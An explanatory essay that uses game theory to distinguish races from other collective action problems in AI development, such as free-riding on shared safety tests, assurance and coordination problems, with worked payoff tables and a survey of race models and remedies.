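# Collective action problems in AI that are not races

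## What collective action problems are, and where races fit among them

A collective action problem arises when an outcome depends on several actors, and each doing what suits it can leave them all worse off than they could have been. Overfishing is an old example. Artificial intelligence (AI) has produced new ones, because companies, governments and users each control only part of what happens. The best known is the race, in which each developer takes less care in order to get ahead of its rivals. Many others are not races, and remedies designed for races may not help with them.

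Inspect Evals is a free collection of tests that show what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request on a website that connects projects with donors, its users include the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the independent evaluator METR and the research institute RAND. Its maintainers asked for $50,000 to keep it going while they looked for steadier funding. At least one grantmaker approved and said others were keen too. Still, it is odd that a tool with such users had to ask donors for so little.

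Suppose an AI developer relies on a shared collection of tests and is deciding whether to help fund it. If others fund the collection, the developer can use it for free. If no one else does, the developer's contribution may not be enough to save it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the general conditions: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. No one in this example is hurrying or trying to beat anyone else, so it is not a race.

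### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices where each person's result depends on what others choose. An actor is anyone who makes such a choice and prefers some results to others, such as a company, a government or a volunteer programmer. Treating a whole company as one actor is a simplification, but usually a tolerable one. A payoff is what a result is worth to an actor, counting everything that actor cares about, such as money or reputation.

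These decisions differ from ordinary ones because the other parties are also trying to anticipate what everyone else will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. For the rock, the kicker needs to know only its weight and the slope, but the person will dodge or kick back. The entry also describes a line of soldiers awaiting an attack. Each reasons that his own presence will probably not decide the battle and may well get him killed, so they all run, even if every one of them is brave and would have preferred that they all stand.

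An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. It can still be bad for every actor, even if they all know it is.

Free-riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing to it. Sometimes the incentive not to contribute leaves a few people providing too little of the good for everyone. It can also lead nobody to contribute, so the good never exists and nobody can free-ride on it. Looking for free riders therefore misses the worst cases, such as a safety test that has no users because nobody wrote it.

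An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a harm. An example of a benefit is the pollination a neighbour's orchard gets from a beekeeper's bees. In AI, a company that uses automated programs to copy a small website may slow the site for its readers.

Whether an externality creates a collective action problem also depends on whom one counts as a member of the group. The encyclopedia's free-rider entry uses climate change as an example. Among nations that persist over centuries, climate change is a collective action problem because all of them end up worse off. Among the rich and old people alive today, it may not be one, because they lose little and the harm falls mostly on others. Similarly, if an AI practice hurts only outsiders, the developers share no loss and would gain nothing from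 an agreement among themselves. There is a shared loss only if the outsiders are counted as part of the group.

### Four kinds of good

The incentive to contribute depends partly on what the actors are trying to provide or preserve. In 1954, Paul Samuelson defined a class of goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. A few years later, Richard Musgrave proposed classifying goods by whether anyone can stop others from using them. Economists now combine the two criteria to distinguish four kinds of goods.

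| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider can keep people out** | Private good: an hour of computing on a particular AI chip | Club good: paid access to a model that its developer keeps on its own servers |
| **Keeping people out is hard** | Common resource: the time of volunteers who maintain open-source AI software | Public good: a published finding about how to make models safer |

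Club goods cause the least difficulty. De Neufville (2021) observes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that private and group interests usually align when a provider can restrict a good to those who have paid and use does not deplete the supply. Incentives go wrong in the bottom row. People overuse a common resource because each user bears only part of the depletion, and they underprovide a public good because each can wait for someone else to supply it.

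A public good can come from a government or a private firm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released the Inspect testing framework as open-source software in April 2024. The code would have been just as much a public good if a private firm had released it. Public money does change the incentives, because when the government paid for Inspect, no developer had to be persuaded to do so. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the public-good framework can help with the challenges of advanced AI as a whole.

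The boundaries in the table are loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which any household could tune in to until digital technology made it possible to exclude people who had not paid. AI developers can also choose whether to exclude people. A model on a company's servers is a club good until the company publishes the trained parameters, after which anyone can copy them. Paid access can become more like a private good when demand peaks and customers compete for the same chips. A single project may also occupy two cells at once. Any number of people can download a free testing tool without using up its code, but its maintainers have limited time, and a surge of users who send in questions and faulty contributions can overwhelm them.

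Legal access can also differ greatly from practical access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, stresses that both properties are matters of degree. Even when an AI system has an open licence, most people may lack the data, computing power or skills to run it. The report also shows how much the everyday sense of "public good" can differ from the economist's. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, certifies open digital tools under a standard that requires relevance to development goals and safeguards against harm, neither of which appears in the table above. At the start of 2026 its registry held 241 verified goods, but no AI system had been formally recognised.

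### Three games

Actors' interests can relate in different ways even when the kind of good is the same. Game theorists describe these relationships with a few simple stories, three of which cover most cases.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they receive token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

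Two developers who share a testing tool can be in the same position. Each would rather split the bill than lose the tool. But if the other pays, each can get the tool for free, and if the other doesn't, paying alone costs more than the tool is worth, so neither pays. Individual and group interests conflict fully here, and talking does not remove the conflict, because a developer who has promised to contribute still gains by not paying when the bill arrives. The problem does not depend on selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that when members of a group rationally pursue any goals, even noble ones, each may achieve less than if they had not acted rationally. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions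 of games.

Not every failure to contribute to a shared good comes from this dilemma. A developer may need a tool so badly that it would build one alone if nobody else did. Refusing to contribute is then no longer its best choice whatever the others do, although it is still tempting once enough of them are contributing. The incentive to contribute also depends heavily on whether the total effort (summation goods), the smallest effort (weakest-link goods) or the largest effort (best-shot goods) sets the level of the good.

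Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of free-riding, argued that a group will not necessarily act on an interest its members share, and that getting it to act becomes harder as the group grows.

The assurance problem, usually called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau, is a less severe case. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, explains how this differs from the prisoner's dilemma. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so a hunter has reason to desert only if he doubts the others. Everyone hunting deer is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone hunting hare, because waiting alone for a deer brings nothing.

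An AI counterpart would be a shared database of model failures that is useful only if every large developer reports to it. Each developer wants to report if the others do, but one that reports alone wastes staff time on an almost empty database. Developers in this situation need good reason to believe that the others will report, rather than penalties for cheating, because none of them wants to cheat.

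Such grounds can be hard to find. In Skyrms's version of the game, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should still hunt hare. Cooperation is also harder in large groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand will hardly manage it. The experiments Skyrms reports are a little more encouraging, since hunting stag is the most common choice in the first round. Groups that start with enough cooperators almost always become wholly cooperative, while the others end up hunting hare. This may not carry over to companies, but if it does, the first few to join a scheme have a disproportionate influence on whether the rest cooperate.

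A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt if the same players expect to meet again and each will stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Cooperation then becomes worthwhile for those who expect it from others. Skyrms adds that repetition only replaces one problem with another, since universal cheating remains an equilibrium. Large AI developers deal with one another year after year, so some of what looks like a prisoner's dilemma among them may be a lack of trust, at least where each can see what the others did.

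In a pure coordination problem, the parties don't even mistrust each other. Their individual and group interests agree, and they only lack information. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. Several AI laboratories are in the same position if they record test results in incompatible formats and none cares which format prevails. A clear announcement may be all they need. Real cases are seldom this simple, because each laboratory would usually like the common format to be its own, which creates some conflict.

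Scholars disagree on whether to call this last kind a collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free-riding reserves the term for cases where interests conflict. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) uses "collective action" for any actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result, which includes coordination. The broader usage suits diagnosing a problem, because an unfunded tool, an empty database and inconsistent formats all look from outside like failures to cooperate, and one cannot tell at the start which of them involves a conflict of interest.

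### What makes something a race

A race is a contest in which an actor's reward depends on being ahead of the others, so any care that takes time also sets the actor back relative to them. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models competition between states in which whoever reaches a major milestone first gains a large advantage. Only this dependence on relative position distinguishes races from other collective action problems. A developer in a race loses when a rival speeds up, even if its own work hasn't changed. By contrast, a developer that declines to pay for a shared testing tool saves the same amount whether its rivals are a year ahead or a year behind.

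"Race" describes where the payoffs come from, while the three games are defined by how players rank the outcomes, so a race is not a fourth game. If each developer would most like to win by skimping on safety while its rivals take care, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If each would prefer that everyone take care, and skimps only for fear of being left behind, it is a stag hunt, and credible reassurance could end it. People who argue about "the AI race" often seem to have different games in mind.

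De Neufville and Baum place races within a broader classification of collective action problems, which they divide mainly by whether individual and group interests align. Those interests conflict in a prisoner's dilemma or a hostile contest over AI, whereas developers who need a common platform mostly want the same thing. They also classify problems by the kind of good at stake and by whether the outcome depends on one actor or on some combination of them. De Neufville's own summary of the paper lists three purposes for collective action on AI, of which only the last concerns races: agreeing on rules and standards, making AI broadly beneficial rather than merely profitable for its developer, and avoiding competition or conflict that makes AI unsafe.

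The literature they reviewed gave races far more prominence than that list suggests. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of its paper, calls potentially dangerous races "one major focus" of the work on AI collective action. The research looked in particular at near-term races for military applications and long-term races towards artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities across the board. The review dates from 2021, so it doesn't cover any shift in focus since then. Researchers may write about races because they judge the stakes there to be highest, so the attention isn't necessarily a mistake.

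De Neufville and Baum do not treat every race as harmful, since a race may bring useful AI sooner. A race becomes dangerous when an actor's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safe and beneficial systems, which depends on how burdensome precautions are and who bears the losses from accidents. Those burdens can also connect a race to collective action problems that began without one. For example, a developer may refuse to fund a shared safety test because others will fund it, or because it needs the engineers it would lend to the project to ship before a competitor. An offer to split the bill would address only the first reason, though the refusal looks the same in either case.

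## How to work out which kind of problem you face

A refusal to help pay for a shared safety test can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Six questions are usually enough to tell these causes apart. It helps to ask them in order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Who acts, and who gains or loses from the result?
2. Would one actor gain by defecting if all the others cooperated?
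3. Does an actor's reward depend on its rank?
4. Do efforts add up, or does the smallest or the largest effort decide the result?
5. Can a provider keep out those who don't pay?
6. Can the others see a defection?

"Defecting" here covers any choice that suits the actor at the group's expense, such as withholding money or cutting a test short.

### Answering the questions

The first step is to make two lists, one of everyone whose choices change the result and one of everyone who gains or loses from it. If the losers are mostly outsiders, someone else will have to make the developers bear the cost. If the lists match, the next step is to check how unequal the actors are. Scott Barrett, a scholar of international cooperation who wrote the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), describes how inequality shaped the treaty that protects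 the ozone layer. Ozone loss is worst near the poles and most dangerous to people with white skin, so rich countries had more at stake than poor ones. Under the treaty's 1990 amendments, they compensated poor countries for the extra cost of complying. Barrett thinks inequality can make a shared good easier to provide, because some actors care enough to pay the others.

One test is whether an actor would still defect if every other actor cooperated. If it would, promises won't be enough and something has to change its payoffs. If it would cooperate, the problem is a lack of trust or information. Current behaviour can't settle this, since people who distrust one another also defect in a stag hunt. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* relies on the same distinction.

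Which kind of problem people face can depend on how long a period one considers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player who cuts corners earns 2.4 in a round against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one, while a careful player earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. In any single round, two careless players do better than two careful ones. But careless players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful expect 59 each, and two who are never careful expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, both would have done better to be careful, which the payoffs from a single round don't show.

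You can test whether rank matters by imagining that a rival pulls further ahead while an actor's own work stays the same. If the actor would lose customers, funding or security as a result, it is in a race to some degree. We need separate evidence to tell whether today's frontier developers are in this position.

The question of how efforts combine goes back to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), which pointed out that economists had traditionally treated every public good as a summation good. Weakest-link goods tend to arise when each person looks after one link of a chain, and best-shot goods when many people seek a single great prize for the community and any one of them might win it.

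Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), arranges global public goods in the same way, from those that one country can supply to those that need every country. Anomaly's review (2009) gives satellite navigation as a good that one country can supply and polio eradication as one that needs every country. Slowing climate change lies in between because most large countries have to take part, but Monaco could refuse without much effect.

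Each kind occurs in AI. Hours spent writing shared safety tests mostly add up. If several companies hold copies of a dangerous model's parameters, one careless company can let them leak, so keeping them secret is a weakest-link good. A published method for finding hidden faults in models is closer to a best-shot good, because a second, inferior method adds little. When the answer isn't obvious, it helps to ask how much worse the result would be if the least diligent actor stopped work, and then if the most diligent one did.

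A provider can charge for something only if it can exclude people who don't pay. Barrett notes that open access to a fishery depends on rules, since a licence system can close it, although international law forbids countries to do this on the high seas. It therefore helps to ask whether exclusion is possible, permitted and wise. A group of developers could withhold its safety findings from developers who hadn't paid, but the non-payers' models would then be more dangerous to everyone.

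Finally, an agreement can deter only breaches that others notice and are willing to respond to. Barrett observes that harsh punishments often hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe. When the United States declined to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the other members knew this and still went ahead with the agreement.

### Five developers with the same budget

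Suppose five identical developers can each spend $4 million on safety. The table gives made-up results, in millions of dollars, for four kinds of problem. In all four, each developer ends up with $6 million if all five cooperate.

| | All five cooperate | One defects alone: the defector gets | One cooperates alone: the cooperator gets | All five defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summation** | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
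| **Weakest link** | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| **Best shot** | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 | 15.1 | −4.8 | 2 |

In the summation case, each contribution gives 2 to every developer. If all contribute, each receives 10, pays 4 and keeps 6. A lone free-rider receives 8 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a developer that contributes pays 4 and gets back 2 from its own contribution, so a payment just above 2 makes contributing the better choice. The developers could fund the payment through a levy of 2.1 each, which goes back to those that contribute. Once everyone contributes, the levy and the payment cancel out and each still has 6. The levy has to be compulsory because developers will otherwise free-ride on it too.

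The weakest-link project gives everyone 10, but only if all five contribute. Nobody gains by defecting alone, since a defector saves 4 and loses 10. The risk is that a developer contributes and someone else doesn't. If each of the other four contributes independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p*⁴. Contributing is worthwhile on average if 10*p*⁴ is more than 4, which requires *p* to be above about 80%. This threshold rises with the size of the group, from 40% with two developers to about 90% with ten.

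A refund guarantee removes the risk that a developer loses its 4 because others don't contribute. The organisers return the money unless all five pay, so a successful scheme never has to pay a refund. This works for money, or for a promise that takes effect when the last developer signs, but not for work already done, such as six months of an engineer's time, because no one can refund it.

Barrett uses a similar test for disease eradication, asking whether the last country with the disease would gain by eliminating it. If so, the countries mainly have to coordinate, and if not, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Smallpox seems to have met the condition for coordination, yet its eradication nearly failed. Some poor countries couldn't afford their part, and rich ones gave little more than they had to, even though about $100 million in international aid helped produce a benefit of roughly $1.35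 billion a year. A weakest-link project may therefore need help for its weakest member as well as a guarantee. If one of the five developers had to spend 12 instead of 4, it would lose 2 even when everyone contributed. The other four would gain 24 between them and could easily cover that loss.

In the best-shot case, everyone gets 10 if anyone contributes. A developer that expects no one else to act will contribute and net 6, but it would rather let another contribute and get the full 10. Game theorists call this stand-off chicken. In one kind of equilibrium, a single developer contributes, but the game doesn't determine which one. If the developers can't agree, each may decide at random. Each is then indifferent between contributing and waiting when there is a 40% chance that the other four all hold back, which means that each holds back about 80% of the time. The chance that all five hold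 back is 0.4^1.25, or 32%, and the chance that two or more contribute to the same work is 27%.

Failure becomes more likely as the number of potential providers grows, because each can leave the job to more others. The chance that nobody contributes is 16% with two developers and 36% with ten. If one developer is chosen to do the job and the cost is split, everyone gets a payoff of 9.2.

This assumes that the good is worth its full cost to at least one actor. Barrett points out that the polio vaccine met that condition, because the United States alone gained enough to justify developing it. Vaccines for diseases found only in poor countries often don't meet it. If the project gave each developer 3 instead of 10, it would still be worth 15 to the group and cost 4, but no developer would pay for it alone.

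Hirshleifer showed that underprovision tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and worse for best-shot goods. The table suggests this is because a lone defector gets nothing in the weakest-link case, 8 in the summation case and 10 in the best-shot case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn and found strong support for this ordering.

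In the race, five developers compete for a prize of 50. Each developer's chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight. A careful developer spends 4 on care and has a weight of 1, while a careless one spends nothing on care and has a weight of 2. Each careless developer also costs every developer, itself included, 1.6 in accidents and lost trust. If all five are careful, each has an expected prize of 10 and keeps 6 after paying for care. If only one is careless, it has 2 of the 6 units of weight, so its expected prize is 16.7 and it keeps 15.1 after the harm. If all five are careless, each again has an expected prize of 10 but loses 8 to the harm and keeps 2.

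A developer now needs a payment of about 9 to stay careful. Without the contest for rank, it would gain only 2.4 from carelessness, which is the 4 it saves minus 1.6 in harm to itself. The other 6.7 comes from taking chances of winning away from its rivals. Making the prize smaller or sharing it would therefore help here. Every 10 taken off the prize reduces the payment needed by 1.3.

Detecting carelessness helps too. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models competition between AI teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, and adds a chance that a careless team is found out, in which case nobody uses its products and it earns nothing. With the figures above, a developer would no longer gain by being the only careless one if it had more than about a 54% chance of losing the prize this way.

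The same race can become an assurance problem if the harm arises differently. Suppose that one careless developer is enough to cause an accident that lowers everyone's payoff by 12, and that more careless developers don't make it worse. Avoiding the accident is then a weakest-link good. If the other four developers are careful, a developer gets 6 by being careful and 4.7 by being careless, so it prefers to be careful. If the other four are careless, the accident will happen anyway, and the developer gets −10.4 by being careful and −2 by being careless. If it expects the others to be either all careful or all careless, it has to be at least 86% sure that they will all be careful before it takes care itself.

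### The five-condition test

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes a different checklist, meant for problems as varied as overgrazing, space debris and working hours that stay long while productivity grows. It has five conditions:

- There are several independent actors.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
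- Seeking an advantage pays whatever the others do.
- Everyone would nevertheless prefer universal restraint to a free-for-all.
- Something makes an agreement hard to enforce.

If the conditions on incentives hold (defection always pays, yet everyone would prefer universal restraint), universal defection is the only equilibrium.

Among the five developers' problems, the summation case and the race meet those conditions. The weakest-link and best-shot cases don't, because in either one a developer sometimes does best by contributing. The checklist is therefore good at identifying problems that trust alone can't solve. But it doesn't include rank, so it groups a problem that a payment of 2 would fix with one that needs 9.

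A formula in the same paper does separate them. Suppose the developers cooperate every year until someone notices a breach, then never cooperate again. The arrangement holds if (1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*, where *G* is the gain from one breach, *v* is the yearly loss once cooperation ends, ψ is the chance that others notice, and δ is the value of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. In the summation case *G* is 2 and *v* is 6, so if others always notice, δ has to be at least 25%. For a race that starts afresh every year, *G* is 9.1 and *v* is 4, so δ has to be at least about 70%. If others notice only one breach in ten, δ has to be at least 77% for summation and 96% for the race. The formula assumes that there are no false alarms. It also gives no reason to expect cooperation in a race for one decisive prize, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

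The November 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier claim about when universal defection is the only equilibrium. With identical actors, it can be the only equilibrium only if each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do. With unequal actors, it can be the only equilibrium even if this is true of just one of them. In Dasdan's example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Player A would get 4 by defecting against a cooperator, but player B would get only 2. B would cooperate if A did, but B can see that A will defect, so both defect. Paying A just over 1 to cooperate would get both to cooperate, whereas paying B would be a waste because A would still defect.

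Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets all five conditions. A developer may capture the market if it alone speeds up, and may become obsolete if it alone holds back. But Dasdan presents these arguments as informal and allows that AI governance may be an assurance problem instead. It would be one if no developer or state gained by being the first to stop holding back.

Researchers disagree about which kind of problem an AI race is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance problem. They start from the premise, shared by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive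 military advantage. If so, rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it, losing control of it would threaten the winner too, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. A state that accepted all this would race only if it expected others to, so the remedy would be a reliable way to verify that others weren't racing. The argument is weaker for states that want the advantage and discount the dangers.

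The same situation may be a prisoner's dilemma under some assumptions and a coordination game under others. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model one such game for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Dasdan, it is a prisoner's dilemma in only part of its range and a coordination game elsewhere. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find four possible outcomes when two states choose between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear losing to each other more than they fear the catastrophe, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they fear the catastrophe enough, both pause. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The diagnosis can therefore change with beliefs about the danger, even if the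 technology stays the same.

Dasdan also combines ratings of the five conditions into a "Tragedy Index". AI governance scores 3,981, against 1,000 for climate change and 40 for ordinary public goods. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements on a scale where each step multiplies by ten, so the gaps look more precise than they are. More importantly, a high score can't show whether a problem calls for a penalty or a guarantee, because the index doesn't require defection to be each party's best choice whatever others do. Bank runs also score 1,000, though they are largely an assurance problem, and deposit insurance removes insured depositors' reason to run.

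### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the weakest-link project fails and its organisers decide the developers are free-riding. They offer 2 for each contribution. This may help a little, because it reduces the confidence each developer needs in each of the others from 80% to 67%. But a developer that pays when another doesn't still loses 2. The organisers have also spent money on a problem that a refund guarantee would have solved for free.

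Such a mistake would show up in what the developers ask and when they join. Before discussing the subsidy, they would want to know who else had signed. They would probably join all at once or not at all, and one withdrawal would set off others. In the summation case, a developer loses 2 by contributing, however many others have contributed, so learning what the others have done shouldn't change its decision. A few private conversations could show which kind of problem the developers face before anyone spends anything.

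Organisers can also mistake a race for free-riding. If they pay each racing developer 2.5 to take care, a developer that is the only careless one still comes out 6.6 ahead. Developers would probably take the money and run the tests that fit their schedules, but drop the ones that delayed a launch. A link between care and the position of rivals is the sign of a race. Compliance would fall when a competitor announced a release date or a larger contract came up, even though neither event made the tests more expensive. The same company might be diligent about a product that had no close competitor.

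### Choosing a remedy

De Neufville and Baum sort remedies into government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of their review. They expect no single kind to solve every AI problem and suggest a mixture. Each depends on different answers to the six questions. Governments can tax and punish, which matters most when actors would defect even if everyone else cooperated. Markets need a provider that can turn away people who don't pay. Self-organisation is more promising when actors already want to cooperate, or when they deal with each other often and can see what the others do.

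The ozone treaty shows how one rule can serve two purposes. Anomaly explains that it imposed trade sanctions on countries that didn't comply, but only once enough countries had signed. The sanctions made free-riding expensive, and the threshold assured early members that they wouldn't be acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only 38 rich countries, which left more than 150 others free to do nothing and gave the rich ones little assurance that their efforts would be enough. Even a well-chosen remedy may fail if cooperation is too expensive, and Anomaly points out that replacing fossil fuels cost far more than replacing the chemicals that damage ozone, which had cheap substitutes.

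The table lists a remedy to try first for each diagnosis. Several may apply to the same case.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up, and each actor gains by holding back | A payment for each contribution, or a compulsory levy | Government, or self-organisation in a small group that can spot breaches |
| The smallest effort decides, and each would contribute if sure of the others | A refund guarantee or a pledge that starts when all have signed, with help for the weakest member | Self-organisation |
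| The largest effort decides | One named provider, with the others sharing its bill | Self-organisation, or a government grant if no one would gain enough to act alone |
| Everyone wants to match and few mind how | A clear public choice of one option | Self-organisation or markets |
| The provider can exclude non-payers without endangering others | A fee, or access for contributors only | Markets |
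| Each use leaves less for other users | A limit on use, or a price that rises with it | Self-organisation, markets or government, depending on who controls access |
| Reward depends on rank, and each would gain by being careless first | A rule that binds all competitors, with inspections and penalties larger than the advantage | Government |
| Reward depends on rank, but nobody would gain by being careless first | An agreement with reliable verification | Self-organisation among companies, or a treaty among states |
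| The losses fall mainly on outsiders | Liability, a tax or a legal limit | Government |

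## How to check whether a race is driving the problem

Many people who worry about AI would say that the race is behind most of these problems. Almost every form of cooperation takes time. A developer that adopts a common standard has to redo some of its tests, and one that lends engineers to a shared safety project has fewer left for its next model. If the delay also drives away customers, investors and staff, a developer that would otherwise have cooperated has a reason not to. In this way, rivalry can turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. It can also make an ordinary subsidy too small, as it did for the five developers above.

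The argument applies to governments too. A state that fears a foreign rival may not want to restrain its own companies, so it never passes the law that could end the race between them. If losing control of AI would be a catastrophe, the race that might cause it deserves attention before smaller problems such as overloaded websites.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each of which could improve its chances by skimping on precautions. More teams, more hostility between them, and more information about one another's capabilities could each raise the danger. Information could do so because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much care it would have to drop to get in front. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*,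 applied similar reasoning to companies. Customers, courts and regulators normally give a company reasons to make safe products, but pressure to be first can outweigh them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected more cooperation where companies trusted each other, shared gains and losses, and had little to lose by cooperating when others didn't or to gain by defecting when others cooperated.

### Two firms that can slow down

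In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team makes one decision and cannot react to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change course, and ask when they would slow down without a government making them.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one. No disaster can happen while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk can grow as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as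 its rival's grows.

In a made-up example, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by roughly 20% and lowers its rival's by roughly 10%, so if both race, both firms' profits grow by about 10% a year. Safety advances at half the top speed. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean keeping exactly to the threshold, and firms that do this therefore grow by about 5% a year but run no risk. The danger jumps to a constant level as soon as either firm passes the threshold, and firms discount future profits by 15% a year.

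Racing together then gives each firm 5 extra percentage points of growth. If the danger is below about 5% a year, both firms prefer to race, and a promise to pace won't last. If a firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens, slowing to the threshold lets it escape the danger for a while, but it gives up 10 points of growth because its rival hasn't slowed. It will keep racing unless the danger exceeds about 10% a year. If the danger is between 5% and 10%, each firm will pace only if the other does.

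The table gives the value of each course as a multiple of a firm's present yearly profit.

| Yearly danger above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| **7%** | 10 | 8.3 | Either |
| **12%** | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

The three rows call for different remedies. At 7% the firms have an assurance problem, which good evidence about each other's plans could solve. At 3% they have no collective action problem between themselves, because both are better off racing. The firms count only their own profits when they weigh a disaster, so the losers are outsiders, and the remedy is liability or a legal limit rather than an agreement between them.

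When firms pace in this model, the leader waits while a firm that is behind races to catch up, so a laggard working at full speed isn't necessarily breaking an understanding. Starting late can make pacing impossible. At 7% danger, two level firms prefer to keep racing if they are already so far above the threshold that safety would need more than about 20 months to reach them.

Faster safety progress helps because it reduces the advantage of racing over pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of the top speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At 7% danger, permanent racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. One answer to the claim that the race comes first is that free-riding on safety research slows safety progress, so a problem that began without a race can make a race harder to stop.

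Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival responds, and keep it even after the rival starts racing too. With the numbers above, pacing at 7% danger could withstand a lag of more than four years. At 5.5% it could withstand only about a year, and at 5.1% about ten weeks. With a longer lag, both firms still prefer pacing to racing, but neither can rely on the other to pace, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

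Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten the lag. This is compatible with the 2016 finding that information makes races more dangerous, because that finding concerns teams that make a single decision and can use information only to judge how much care to drop. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch a breach.

The model leaves out a good deal. It has only two firms, and with five or ten it would probably be harder to tell who had broken away and to respond effectively. The firms don't control safety progress, although real developers decide how many people work on it. In the version with a lag, a hidden AI model creates no danger until its release, which is a strange assumption when some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. On the other hand, the firms care only about profit,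 and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

### A race that danger doesn't deter

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a model first circulated in December 2025. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that the prospect of a catastrophe won't restrain two rivals if both would suffer equally.

In a simple example, the first side to deploy a powerful AI system wins 100 and the other side gets nothing. There is a 30% chance that the system goes wrong and each side loses 400, whoever deployed it. The first to deploy can expect 70 from the prize and a loss of 120 from the risk, or −50 overall. The side that waits can expect −120. Both therefore rush to deploy, even though both would get zero if neither did. If the damage rises to 4,000, the first to deploy can expect −1,130 and the other side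 −1,200. Going first is still better by 70, because the extra damage falls equally on both sides. Tan calls the conditions under which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters wouldn't serve as a warning either, because the prize for winning would remain.

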